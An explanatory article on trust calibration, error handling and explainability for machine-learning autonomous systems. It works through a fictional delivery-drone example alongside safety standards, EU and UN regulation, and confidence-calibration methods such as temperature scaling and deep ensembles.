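# Trust calibration, error handling and explainability in machine-learning autonomous systems

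## What trust calibration, error handling and explainability are

Many drones, cars and robots steer themselves with machine-learning software, which engineers train on examples instead of writing rule by rule. This software copes with scenes too varied for any list of rules, but it also makes mistakes that nobody can list in advance, so the people around the machine have to judge when to let it continue and when to step in. Error handling means estimating how often the system will be wrong, noticing when it is, and choosing what happens next. Explainability refers to methods for telling people why the system acted as it did. Trust calibration means matching people's trust to what the system can do in the current conditions.

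In a fictional example, a delivery company's drones make 10,000 landing approaches a month. On each approach, a classifier (a trained model that sorts images into categories) proposes a landing site, such as a lawn or a driveway. Of these sites, 200 are unsafe because of obstacles such as a washing line or a sleeping dog, but nobody knows in advance which ones. The drone can consult a remote supervisor before it lands.

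### How the machines work

The traditional design is a chain of modules. Perception turns the output of cameras and other sensors into a description of the surroundings. Prediction estimates where moving objects will go, planning picks a path, and control converts the path into steering and braking, or into rotor speeds. In *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) say the weakness of this design is that later stages amplify the mistakes of earlier ones. If the drone's perception module labels a weed-covered pond as grass, a planner that works correctly will still plot a descent into the water.

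End-to-end designs replace the chain with one neural network that maps sensor data straight to a path or to control commands. The network learns by imitating expert drivers or by trial and error. This design removes the hand-built interfaces between modules, where engineers could check intermediate results. Hu and colleagues describe such networks as largely "black boxes" that are fragile in rare situations the training data barely cover.

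A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and a verbal instruction and outputs movements, often with a written reason. Hu and colleagues write the general form as *a* = *H*(*F*(*x*)), where *x* is the input, *F* is a large model that handles both pictures and text, and *H* is a smaller component that converts *F*'s internal result into an action *a*. Some versions do everything in one system, while others use a slow language model for guidance and a fast conventional planner to draw the path and enforce the physical limits.

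NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026) is a current example, an open model with 34 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It receives several camera views, text and the car's recent motion, and returns 64 points covering the next 6.4 seconds of travel. It also returns a text that links the driving decision to things in the scene, which NVIDIA calls a Chain-of-Causation trace. A model of this size is too big for a car. NVIDIA plans to compress it to about 2 billion parameters and run it beside a conventional system, according to Nikkei Business's report on the E2E Autonomous Driving Summit (2026). An arbitration layer would choose between the paths the two systems propose. *Lucid's 25,000 Bolt robotaxis will run on Nvidia's self-driving software* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the ride-hailing company Bolt has picked Alpamayo software for at least 25,000 robotaxis in Europe.

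### Who depends on them

A supervising driver or pilot watches the machine and can take over within seconds. A remote assistant advises a vehicle that still drives itself, and the drone company's supervisor has much the same job. Passengers can do little once they are under way, so their main decision is whether to get in. Investigators arrive afterwards and mainly need records.

Autonomous systems can endanger bystanders, who never chose to rely on them. On November 5, 2026, three driverless Waymo taxis drove into a construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. A day later, another moved to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports Waymo's statement that the Burlingame encounters caused no injuries or collisions. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles still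 saw an imminent hazard and barred the company's driverless cars from every freeway in California, citing repeated incursions into zones where construction workers were present. A line of text on the screen might have satisfied a passenger, but the department will keep the ban until Waymo shows that its cars detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

### Faults, errors and failures

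Engineers who study dependable computing distinguish between failures, errors and faults, words that everyday speech uses interchangeably. Most follow the definitions in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A *failure* is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the known or supposed cause of an error.

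In the pond example, the fault might be a training set with hardly any weed-covered ponds, which lies dormant for months until a drone flies over one. The label "grass" in the drone's memory is the error, and landing in the water is the failure. Error handling takes place between the two. Many errors never cause a failure, as Avižienis and colleagues stress. The supervisor may reject the site, or a gust may force the drone to go round again and pick another. Machine-learning engineers use "error" a little differently, for any wrong output of a model, but the two usages agree here. Each of the 200 unsafe proposals is an error, and it becomes a failure only if the drone acts on it.

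A system can also meet its specification and still fail, if the specification doesn't describe the job adequately. This is a persistent problem with learned systems, because nobody can write down everything that makes a back garden safe to land in. After an Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona in 2018, investigators found that its software recognised pedestrians very accurately in simulation but did much worse with people who behaved unexpectedly, for instance by jaywalking or walking beside a bicycle (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, *Trusted Partners*, 2021).

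### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The standard definitions come from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on the subject. It defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour. The drone supervisor relies on the classifier when accepting its site, relies on it less when checking the picture first, and does not rely on it when overriding it.

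The distinction between the attitude and the act matters because other things also affect what people do. Lee and See describe a sequence in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions turn into behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. A supervisor with a long queue may approve a site without much trust in it, and an operator may trust the automation but have no time to switch it on. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's 1995 definition instead treats trust as the *willingness* to be vulnerable to another party. Lee and See acknowledge that this definition is more widely used, but object that it blurs the effect of trust with the effects of workload or self-confidence. One experiment they cite gives some support to separating disposition from conduct. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation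 caught 53.4 percent of its failures, while low scorers caught 18.7 percent.

Trustworthiness is a property of the machine. In *Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems*, Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues (2024) call a system trustworthy in a scenario when it meets the user's requirements there. To be fully trustworthy, it must meet them throughout its operational design domain, the range of places, weather, speeds and traffic it is designed for. Trustworthiness therefore varies with the task. While California kept Waymo's cars off its freeways, the company was providing more than half a million trips a week on surface streets, and no single level of trust in Waymo would suit both kinds of road.

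Trust is *calibrated* when it matches the system's trustworthiness for the task and conditions at hand. Overtrust is more trust than the system's performance warrants, and undertrust is less. Lee and See add two properties. *Resolution* is how much trust changes when capability changes. A supervisor who trusts an excellent classifier and a mediocre one almost equally has poor resolution. *Specificity* is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments or to the machine as a whole. A supervisor with high specificity trusts a drone over open lawns at noon but watches it closely over cluttered yards at dusk.

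In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance on automation *misuse* and the neglect of useful automation *disuse*. They used *abuse* for cases where designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance. According to Lee and See, overtrust may lead to misuse, and undertrust to disuse. Their examples of misuse include the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew let it drift off course for 24 hours. For disuse they cite paper mills where operators rejected automatic controllers.

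Disuse can be reasonable. Parasuraman and Riley observe that false alarms commonly cause it, and designers often cause false alarms by ignoring how rare the dangerous condition is. Most of the sites the drones propose are safe, so a poorly tuned warning could sound mainly over safe lawns. A supervisor could reasonably learn to ignore that warning, but would then miss a real hazard such as the washing line.

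### Two things called calibration

Calibrated trust is a property of a person's attitude. It differs from *confidence calibration*, which means that a model's predicted probabilities match how often it is right. When a well-calibrated classifier gives sites a 90 percent chance of being safe, about nine in ten of them are safe.

Neither kind of calibration guarantees the other. The classifier's confidence figures may be excellent while the supervisor approves everything without looking at them. A supervisor with long experience may also have learned how much to discount figures that are far too high.

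Researchers use the word "confidence" to mean different things. Cancro, Pan and Foulds (2022), in their survey *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You*, compared two studies that seemed to agree that showing people a system's "confidence" affects their trust. One study used the word for the system's past success rate, and the other for how closely the present case resembled the training data. They point out that even if a system scored 99 percent in testing, its supervisor cannot tell from that score whether the system is wrong in the present case. The supervisor also cannot tell from it whether the input is *out-of-distribution*, meaning unlike the data on which the model was trained. They argue that even a high stated confidence is useless for such an input.

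They also use "trust calibration" more narrowly than Lee and See do, to mean the decision to accept or reject one particular recommendation. The two senses are compatible, because a supervisor can have the right general opinion of the classifier and still need help deciding whether to accept its recommendation for a particular lawn on a particular day.

### Transparency, interpretability and explanation

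People also use *transparency*, *interpretability* and *explanation* loosely, but the three can be usefully distinguished. Transparency is how much people can find out about a system, including its training data, test results, known limits and logs. Interpretability is whether a person can follow how the model itself gets from input to output. A person can follow a decision tree with six branches but not a network with 34 billion parameters, even if its maker publishes every parameter. An explanation is an account of a system's behaviour for a particular audience, and engineers can provide one even for a model that nobody can interpret.

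Some explanations describe sensitivity, or how a change in the input would change the result. For example, the classifier would have rejected the site if the lawn had been two metres narrower. Others show which parts of the image most influenced the result. *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* (Sanneman and Shah, 2020) sorts explanations by Lee and See's three bases of trust, which are purpose (what the designers built the system for), process (how it works) and performance (how well it does). In the paper's example, a factory robot gives a purpose explanation when it tells a co-worker that it can lift parts of up to 10 kilograms but cannot sense whether anyone is in its workspace. Knowing about that sensing limit matters more for the co-worker's safety than knowing how the robot's algorithms work.

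An explanation is *faithful* when it states what caused the behaviour. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Gammelli and Pavone (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish functional reasoning, which is generated text that improves a model's performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model reached its decision. A model could drive better because it generated the text, even if its decision had other causes.

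### How each affects the others

Errors lower trust. In the driving experiment of *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025), participants trusted an automated car significantly less after a drive in which it made errors than after a flawless one. The experimenters also varied how risky the car seemed, which changed participants' trust at the outset but had no significant direct effect after the drive. Trust may also fall more easily than it rises. Liebherr and colleagues cite work in which users reacted more strongly to a loss of reliability than to an equal gain. However, a fall in trust is a correction when a supervisor trusted the classifier too much.

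Explanations can raise trust without changing performance. Suppose the drone company adds a caption to every proposal, "flat grass, no people nearby". The classifier has not changed and 200 of its sites are still unsafe, but the supervisor may now approve them faster. For this reason, Sanneman and Shah argue that explanations should aim to align trust with the robot's true capabilities rather than to increase it.

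A driving model's written rationale for its decision may also be wrong. For *CausalDriveBench* (2026), researchers gave two driving models contradictory rationales for the same scene, prescribing emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration. The planned path hardly changed as long as the model had its camera view or its record of recent motion, and the researchers called the rationale "functionally decorative". One of the two models was Alpamayo 1.5. NVIDIA says that the traces of a successor to that model provide insight into why it made a driving decision. The newer model may do better, but its fluent prose is not evidence that it does. Good driving is not evidence either, since a planner can choose a safe path and give a misleading reason for it, as *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out. Researchers can therefore study driving and explanations separately, as *What Did My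 Car Say?* (2024) does by pairing correct driving with faulty explanations.

Finally, a person's trust in the machine determines whether they catch an error it hands over. Cancro and colleagues describe how the operators of a Patriot missile battery trusted its targeting system and shot down a Royal Air Force jet. The drone company faces a milder form of this risk whenever a drone refers a doubtful site to its supervisor. The referral helps only if the supervisor looks at the picture and is prepared to refuse. A supervisor who has approved hundreds of good lawns in a row may not look carefully at the next one, while one who has stopped trusting the classifier may send parcels back from gardens where the drone could have landed safely.

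## Setting requirements: which errors matter and who must catch them

Before the first delivery, the drone company's engineers must write down the operational design domain, list the errors that could occur in it and rate the harm each could do. They assign every serious error to a machine or a person that must catch it, and state what information that machine or person needs and by when.

They will probably repeat these steps. Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, point out that most conventional processes treat requirements as complete and fixed before a system goes into operation. This approach suits a lift better than a classifier that its makers retrain every few months.

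### Writing down the operating conditions

A domain for the drones might cover private gardens and driveways in two named towns, in daylight and dry weather, with wind below 10 metres per second and a working data link to the supervisor. The drone or its dispatcher should be able to measure every limit. For example, a dispatcher can check whether a weather station reports visibility of at least three kilometres, but "good visibility" is too vague. For cars, the code of practice from EUCAR (2022), the European car industry's research council, consists of 155 main questions, some of them about the operational design domain.

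*Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* argues that a defined operating domain can narrow what developers have to prove only if the vehicle has strategies for staying inside it. One is to enter a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state. The paper calls for several of these conditions because a machine may have lost different abilities. For example, a drone that meets rising wind may be able to fly home, while one with a failing motor has to land in the nearest field the company has surveyed.

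Conditions also change within the domain. German drivers learn to keep a following distance, in metres, of half their speed in kilometres per hour, and they instinctively leave more room when it starts to rain. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety implications of transitioning through operational design domains* notes that automated cars lack this instinct and follow their safety models. If the domain includes rain, the requirements must also specify a following distance for wet roads. Temporary changes are easy to miss. A domain that lists "freeways" includes a freeway that a road crew closed an hour ago. Waymo's cars had trouble with such closures in California.

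### Listing the errors

Engineers can sort errors by what goes wrong, because a safeguard against one class may be useless against another. A cleaner camera lens, for instance, will not fix a planning error. The examples below are invented.

| Error class | Example | Possible safeguard | What the safeguard needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed object | A drone's classifier overlooks a washing line | A second sensor or a closer picture | A clear view of the descent path |
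| Wrong confidence | A drone's classifier reports 99 percent confidence on gravel driveways, where it is right 80 percent of the time | Engineers who correct the figures before release | Outcomes of earlier landings on gravel |
| Out-of-distribution input | A warehouse robot trained on cardboard boxes meets a transparent crate | A runtime monitor, which watches for signs of likely failure | A measure of how far the input differs from the training data |
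| Bad plan | A car detects a cyclist but plans to overtake on a blind bend | A rule-based check of the path | The planned path and the distance the car can see |
| Sensor degradation | Dirt gradually covers a car's side camera | A self-test that compares sensors | Readings from an overlapping sensor |
| Wrong human advice | A remote assistant using delayed video tells a car that a junction is clear | The car's own collision avoidance | Live sensor data and the authority to refuse advice |
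| Wrong explanation | A robot arm reports that it stopped for a person, but a failing joint stopped it | A technician who checks before restarting | A time-stamped fault log |

A single event can involve several classes of error. Fresh snow is out-of-distribution for a classifier trained in summer, and it may hide a flower bed while the classifier still reports high confidence. Engineers should list all three errors, since each may need a different safeguard.

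The safeguard can also be missing when the machine needs it. In *Dependability of UAV-Based Networks and Computing Systems*, Zhang, Furqan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 458 papers on drones and found that the papers mentioned network disconnection more than any other threat. A remote supervisor cannot catch errors without a connection, so "supervisor unreachable" belongs on the list too.

### Hazards without a broken part

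Much of safety engineering deals with parts that fail. ISO 26262, for example, covers malfunctions in the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles. But a drone can crash even when every part works as designed, for example by hitting a washing line too thin for its camera to show. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards of this kind in road vehicles. It defines "safety of the intended functionality" as the absence of unreasonable risk from a function that is badly specified or not good enough for the situation. It also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse.

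The standard divides scenarios into four groups by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. A dry, open lawn is known and safe, while a washing line is known and hazardous once somebody has reported it. An unknown hazardous scenario is one that nobody at the company has thought of, perhaps a trampoline that looks like tarmac from above. Unknown safe scenarios are also unanticipated, but they are harmless.

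Engineers aim to shrink both hazardous groups, the known and the unknown. They look for *triggering conditions*, the scene features that set off the dangerous behaviour, such as a thin object against grass. Once they know of a hazard, they can improve the function or restrict its use, and then test the result. They need long trials, varied simulations and field reports to find unknown hazards.

No search can show that no unknown hazards are left. Suppose the company flies *N* trial approaches and meets no new hazard. If each approach had a probability *p* of revealing one, the probability of this result would be (1 − *p*)^*N*. Setting this to 5 percent gives *p* ≈ 3/*N*. After 10,000 approaches with no new hazard, the company can be 95 percent confident only that new hazards appear in fewer than about 3 approaches in 10,000. At its rate of flying, that could still mean three a month. The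 calculation also assumes that later deliveries resemble the trials, so trials flown in summer are weak evidence about autumn.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance on machine learning in road vehicles. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It builds on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 and gives the learned component its own life cycle, in which engineers derive measurable safety requirements for the model, set requirements for its data, analyse the causes of its errors and monitor it after release. The requirement "detect washing lines" might become "find 95 percent of lines at least 3 millimetres thick", measured on pictures from every season and kind of light in the domain. Chance and colleagues describe a similar method called AMLAS, whose six stages run alongside the model's development. AMLAS always bases the safety requirements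 on the model's performance and robustness.

### Rating the harm

Counting errors does not show which ones matter most. Suppose 60 of the month's 200 unsafe sites are soggy lawns, where the drone tips over and spoils the parcel, and 10 have washing lines that could bring it down on somebody. The washing lines matter more, even though they are rarer. Under ISO 26262, car engineers rate a hazard by its *severity* (how badly it could injure people), *exposure* (how often the situation arises) and *controllability* (whether the driver or others could still avoid the harm).

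Controllability ratings can go out of date as drivers come to trust the automation more. Engineers may base the ratings on trials with alert drivers who have just heard that the automation makes mistakes. After a year of smooth trips, those drivers may be looking at their phones, which makes the same hazard harder to control.

An error will cause roughly *n* × *m* failures each month, where *n* is the number of times the error occurs that month and *m* is the share that gets past every safeguard. The company should set a separate limit on failures for each level of severity. Otherwise, it could accept a deadly error because the error causes few failures.

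### Choosing a machine or a person

A machine safeguard suits errors that develop quickly or leave signs that only a sensor can detect. In aviation, ASTM F3269 sets out how to use one around a function too complex to verify fully, such as a neural network. Developers must first define the bounds of safe behaviour. For the drones, one bound might be "never descend below 6 metres unless the space underneath is clear". Developers then need a monitor that detects when the aircraft is about to leave those bounds, and a switch that hands control to a simpler backup function. The complex function can remain unproven, but developers must verify the monitor, the switch and the backup.

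The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by how much authority people keep. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems work with one as a team, and Level 3 systems decide and act largely by themselves. According to Chance and colleagues, EASA's first concept paper gave usable guidance for Level 1, and a second issue extended it to Level 2 in March 2024. EASA expects developers to define the learned component's operational design domain, control its data and training, and monitor whether its inputs and outputs stay within limits. Users need procedures for responding to the monitor's alerts. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on turning this approach into detailed specifications. A drone that lands by itself and consults a supervisor only when uncertain looks like Level 3, which the 2024 guidance does not cover.

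A person suits errors that take judgement, provided there is time for it. For a remote supervisor, the condition is

*t*(link) + *t*(notice) + *t*(decide) + *t*(act) < *t*(harm)

where *t*(link) is the delay in both directions and *t*(harm) is the time between the first visible sign of the error and the damage. If the supervisor's screen shows no sign of the error, extra time does not help.

### What people need to know, and when

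IEEE 7001, a standard approved in 2021, helps engineers specify what information each of five groups should get: users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale from 0, no transparency, to 5. For users, level 1 is accessible information such as a manual, and level 2 adds interactive training. At level 3, users can ask why the system has just done something and get a brief, immediate answer. At level 4, they can ask what it would do in a given situation. At level 5, the system explains its behaviour continuously and adapts the explanation to the user's needs.

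Chance and colleagues note that engineers can use the standard to assess an existing system or specify a new one. The drone company might choose level 3 for its supervisor but put more effort into the records that investigators will need. The highest level is not always best, because a running commentary could distract a supervisor who has 20 seconds to look at a picture. The levels mainly describe an explanation's form, so engineers must test separately whether it is true. EASA's guidance also requires developers to decide when an explanation will reach the user, taking into account how urgent the situation is.

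### What European law requires

Articles 13 to 15 of the EU AI Act cover transparency, oversight and accuracy for high-risk AI systems. Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output. The instructions must state how accurate the system is, which foreseeable circumstances could create risks and how people should oversee it. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. Those overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, override its output and stop it safely. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

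Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and requires providers to declare their accuracy figures, but it sets no minimum. The drone classifier is right about 98 percent of the time, and whether that is appropriate depends on what happens when it is wrong. Article 26 requires the people who oversee the system to have competence, training and authority, but neither it nor Article 14 specifies how many seconds they should be given to react.

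These articles will not apply directly to most cars and drones. Annex I of the Act lists product laws in two sections. Products under Section A, such as surgical robots, must meet the high-risk requirements themselves. Section B covers sectors with their own approval systems, including road vehicles and aircraft. For those products, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) leaves only a few of the Act's articles in force, mainly ones that amend the sector laws. Under the European Commission's *Article 107*, new vehicle-approval rules on AI safety components must take the high-risk requirements "into account". The aviation amendments use the same phrase. This wording gives regulators some freedom, so a drone maker needs to read the aviation rules as well as the Act.

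The Omnibus also moved machinery, including many industrial robots, from Section A to Section B. The wording for machinery is stronger, because the Commission must add health and safety requirements to machinery law that ensure the Act's relevant high-risk requirements "are reflected". These must apply by August 2, 2028.

The Omnibus came into force on July 27, 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late. The rules now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as certain systems for managing road traffic, and from August 2, 2028 to products under Annex I. The Act's general application date of August 2, 2026 did not change (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026).

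### The United Nations rules for automated driving

In June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of two legal instruments, a Global Technical Regulation and UN Regulation No. 185. Countries are expected to bring the Global Technical Regulation into their own law. A country that decides it cannot do so must give the reason in writing, according to *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. UN Regulation No. 185 lets participating countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals.

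Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on July 30. It will count as adopted, and take effect, unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months (by the end of January 2027).

The draft global rule requires an automated driving system to perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports. Manufacturers need a safety management system and a safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence). They must also record safety data and report serious events. The rules rely more on these duties than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

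In its comments on the draft, Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, objected that a hypothetical careful driver is not enough without objective criteria. It also wanted independent checks to keep safety cases from becoming "unreviewed self-attestations". Its proposals for incident reports fit the procedure here well. A report would state whether the car had left its operational design domain, whether it had asked a person to intervene, and whether remote assistance was involved. It would also give the miles driven, since crash counts mean little without them.

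The rules are most specific about people as safeguards. Some driving features rely on a *fallback user*, a person who takes control on request. According to *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, the system must check that this person is ready before handing over control, and the car must bring itself to a safe state if nobody responds. A manufacturer therefore cannot make the human the only safeguard. China's mandatory standard has a similar rule for a user who fails to take over, and GlobalAutoRegs reports that it applies to new vehicle types from July 1, 2027.

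One company may build a robotaxi and another may employ its remote assistants. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed amendments that would divide responsibilities between manufacturers and operators, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The UN rules cover only wheeled vehicles, so none of this binds the drone company, but it must also decide who is responsible for what.

### A washing line, from start to finish

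The drone hovers at 30 metres while its classifier chooses a site. The domain includes gardens in daylight, and this garden has a washing line 4 millimetres thick, hanging 2 metres above the grass. The drone's picture is 4,000 pixels wide and covers 40 metres of ground, so each pixel covers about a centimetre and the line is less than half a pixel wide. The classifier misses the line and proposes the lawn. This is the kind of hazard that ISO 21448 describes, because no part has failed. Such misses happen about 10 times a month, or once in 1,000 approaches, and the company rates the hazard as severe because a tangled drone could fall on someone.

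The first draft of the requirements reads, "The remote supervisor monitors the descent and aborts if there is an obstacle." This is the usual mistake of naming a person as the safeguard without checking whether a person could do the job.

The supervisor's video is compressed to 1,000 pixels across, so at 30 metres the line is a tenth of a pixel wide. It is a full pixel wide only when the drone is about 3 metres above it. Descending at 2 metres per second, the drone will hit the line 1.5 seconds later. If the video takes half a second to arrive and the command takes half a second to return, the supervisor has half a second to notice the line, decide and press the button. A bright line might be visible a little earlier, but the supervisor has watched hundreds of descents without seeing one. An investigator could easily attribute an accident to human error.

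Asking the supervisor to approve the site before the descent would solve the time problem, but the line would still be invisible in the picture. The caption "flat grass, no people nearby", though true, would make matters worse.

A better requirement is for the drone to pause at 6 metres, 4 metres above the line, and take another picture. At that distance the line is about 3 pixels wide at the camera's full resolution, so a program trained to find thin objects has a reasonable chance of detecting it. If the program finds no line, the drone continues. If it finds one, the drone climbs away. If the result is unclear, the drone hovers for up to 60 seconds and sends the supervisor a full-resolution crop of the picture, with the suspected line marked and the remaining time displayed. If the supervisor doesn't reply in that time, the drone leaves. The supervisor is a sensible safeguard for these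 doubtful cases because they have a detailed image and time to examine it.

Suppose this check as a whole lets through 5 percent of the lines. Then *n* × *m* = 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, or one descent into a washing line every two months. The company may well find that too many. It could also ask the customer, who can look out of the window and is far better placed than the supervisor to say whether the washing is out. If asking the customer catches 80 percent of the remaining lines, the figure falls to 0.1 a month, or about one every ten months. This assumes that customers report the lines the drone misses as reliably as other lines, which the company would have to test. The company could also make the detector more sensitive, though this would give the supervisor more false alarms.

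## Making the system's confidence match its error rate

The drone's check for washing lines separates clear results from unclear ones, so it needs a confidence score from the detector. The landing-site classifier also gives a confidence score for each lawn and driveway. These scores are useful only if they reflect how often each model is wrong, and the scores from a newly trained network often do not.

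### Why neural networks are often overconfident

A classifier's last layer produces a raw score, or *logit*, for each category. The softmax function converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which engineers read as probabilities. Training adjusts the network to raise the probability of the correct label for each training picture. A large network eventually gets nearly all of those pictures right, but training can still push a probability of 0.95 towards 0.999 by making the logits larger. The network makes more mistakes on new pictures, yet its probabilities stay almost as extreme.

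Softmax also divides the full 100 percent among the categories the engineers chose. If the drone's classifier has only "safe" and "unsafe", it cannot report that a frozen pond is outside its training data. It may rate the ice 99 percent safe because ice looks like a patio.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) argued that modern networks are poorly calibrated despite their accuracy. But Minderer and colleagues found in 2021 that more accurate networks are generally better calibrated and easier to correct, according to *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025). Some driving models also start out fairly well calibrated. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026) reports calibration errors below 10 percent, before any correction, for models that predict lane changes.

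### Noise and lack of knowledge

*Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the input. A picture taken at dusk may not contain enough detail to tell a garden hose from a low fence wire, and training on thousands more pictures like it would not help. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned. A classifier that has never seen artificial turf may be unsure about it, but a few hundred labelled examples could fix that. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of aleatoric uncertainty from robotics, where human demonstrators may do the same task in several valid ways, so the data do not contain a single correct movement.

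The two kinds of uncertainty need different remedies. A closer picture may resolve the uncertainty about the hose, but for the turf the company needs new training data or a person's judgement. A single probability of 0.7 doesn't show which remedy applies. Some methods try to isolate epistemic uncertainty, but Keller and colleagues warn that many of the resulting scores still partly reflect noise.

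### Measuring the mismatch

To compute the *expected calibration error* (ECE), engineers sort predictions into groups by stated confidence. In each group they compare the average confidence with the share of predictions that were right, and then they average the gaps, weighted by group size:

ECE = Σ (*n*(*g*) / *N*) × |accuracy(*g*) − confidence(*g*)|

where *n*(*g*) is the number of predictions in group *g* and *N* is the total. Suppose the drone company's staff check a month of 10,000 approaches afterwards.

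| Group | Approaches | Stated confidence | Unsafe sites | Share actually safe | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8,000 | 0.995 | 40 | 0.995 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1,500 | 0.97 | 90 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.0045 |
| C | 500 | 0.94 | 70 | 0.86 | 0.08 | 0.0040 |

The ECE is only 0.0085, less than one percentage point, even though group C has a stated risk of 6 percent and an observed risk of 14 percent. The ECE is low because it weights each group by size, and group A is perfectly calibrated and sixteen times as large as group C. Over the whole month, the stated figures imply 115 unsafe sites, but the staff found 200. The company should therefore check the gap in every group, especially the riskiest one. Group C's 14 percent is an estimate based on 70 out of 500, with a margin of about 3 percentage points either way.

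A low ECE does not show that a model can tell good cases from bad. A classifier that rated every site 98 percent safe would have an ECE of zero, since 98 percent of the sites are safe, but it would be useless for choosing between them. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point and uses the Brier score, which reflects both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting safe as 1 and unsafe as 0, so lower is better. The constant 98 percent rating scores 0.0196, and the drone classifier scores slightly better at 0.0189, despite its worse ECE.

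### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number, the temperature *T*, before softmax:

*p*(*k*) = exp(*z*(*k*)/*T*) / Σ exp(*z*(*j*)/*T*)

Here *z*(*k*) is the logit for category *k*, and the sum runs over all categories *j*. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. Engineers choose the *T* that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood, a measure that heavily penalises confident mistakes, on labelled examples not used in training. The method needs no retraining and almost no computing time. It keeps the categories in the same order, so the classifier's accuracy does not change.

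A single temperature can't correct errors that vary with confidence. In the drone example, a temperature of about 1.52 would lower group C's confidence from 0.94 to the correct 0.86. But it would also lower group A's from 0.995 to 0.97, giving a stated risk of 3 percent when the true risk is 0.5 percent. *Platt scaling* adds a second number by replacing the log-odds *z* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) with α*z* + β. With α = 1.37 and β = −1.96, the three groups' confidences become 0.995, 0.943 and 0.859, which are almost exactly right. *Isotonic regression* is more flexible because it fits a rising step curve of any shape, but it needs more data.

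Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, compared these corrections on a network that locates objects in 3D from a car's six cameras. They fitted the corrections on 40 percent of the validation data and tested on the rest. The calibration error, which here compares confidence with the share of reported objects that were real, was 8.6 percent before correction, 7.9 percent with a single temperature, 5.3 percent with a separate temperature for each object category, and 3.0 percent with isotonic regression for each category. An object the network misses has no confidence figure, so it does not count towards this error, and neither would the washing lines the drone failed to detect.

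### Deep ensembles

To build a deep ensemble, engineers train several networks on the same data from different random starting points and average their probabilities. The networks' predictions tend to be similar for familiar pictures and differ for unfamiliar ones, so their spread is a rough guide to epistemic uncertainty. Training and running five networks takes about five times as much computation as one. The networks may also learn much the same thing, as Keller and colleagues point out, and then make the same mistake. For example, if the training data contain no frozen ponds, all five may classify the ice as a patio.

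Engineers can reduce computation by having several output sections share most of the network. Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich (2026), in *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation*, attached ten output sections to one shared image encoder to label every pixel in street scenes. The calibration error fell from 0.95 to 0.65 percent, but processing time rose from 59 to 315 milliseconds per picture and the labelling became slightly less accurate.

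Ensembles can also do worse than a single network. Beemelmanns and colleagues combined six networks, and the calibration error of their camera system rose from 8.6 to 9.1 percent while its detection accuracy fell. The networks produced slightly different boxes for each object, and the software that merged the boxes often treated neighbouring traffic cones or barriers as one object.

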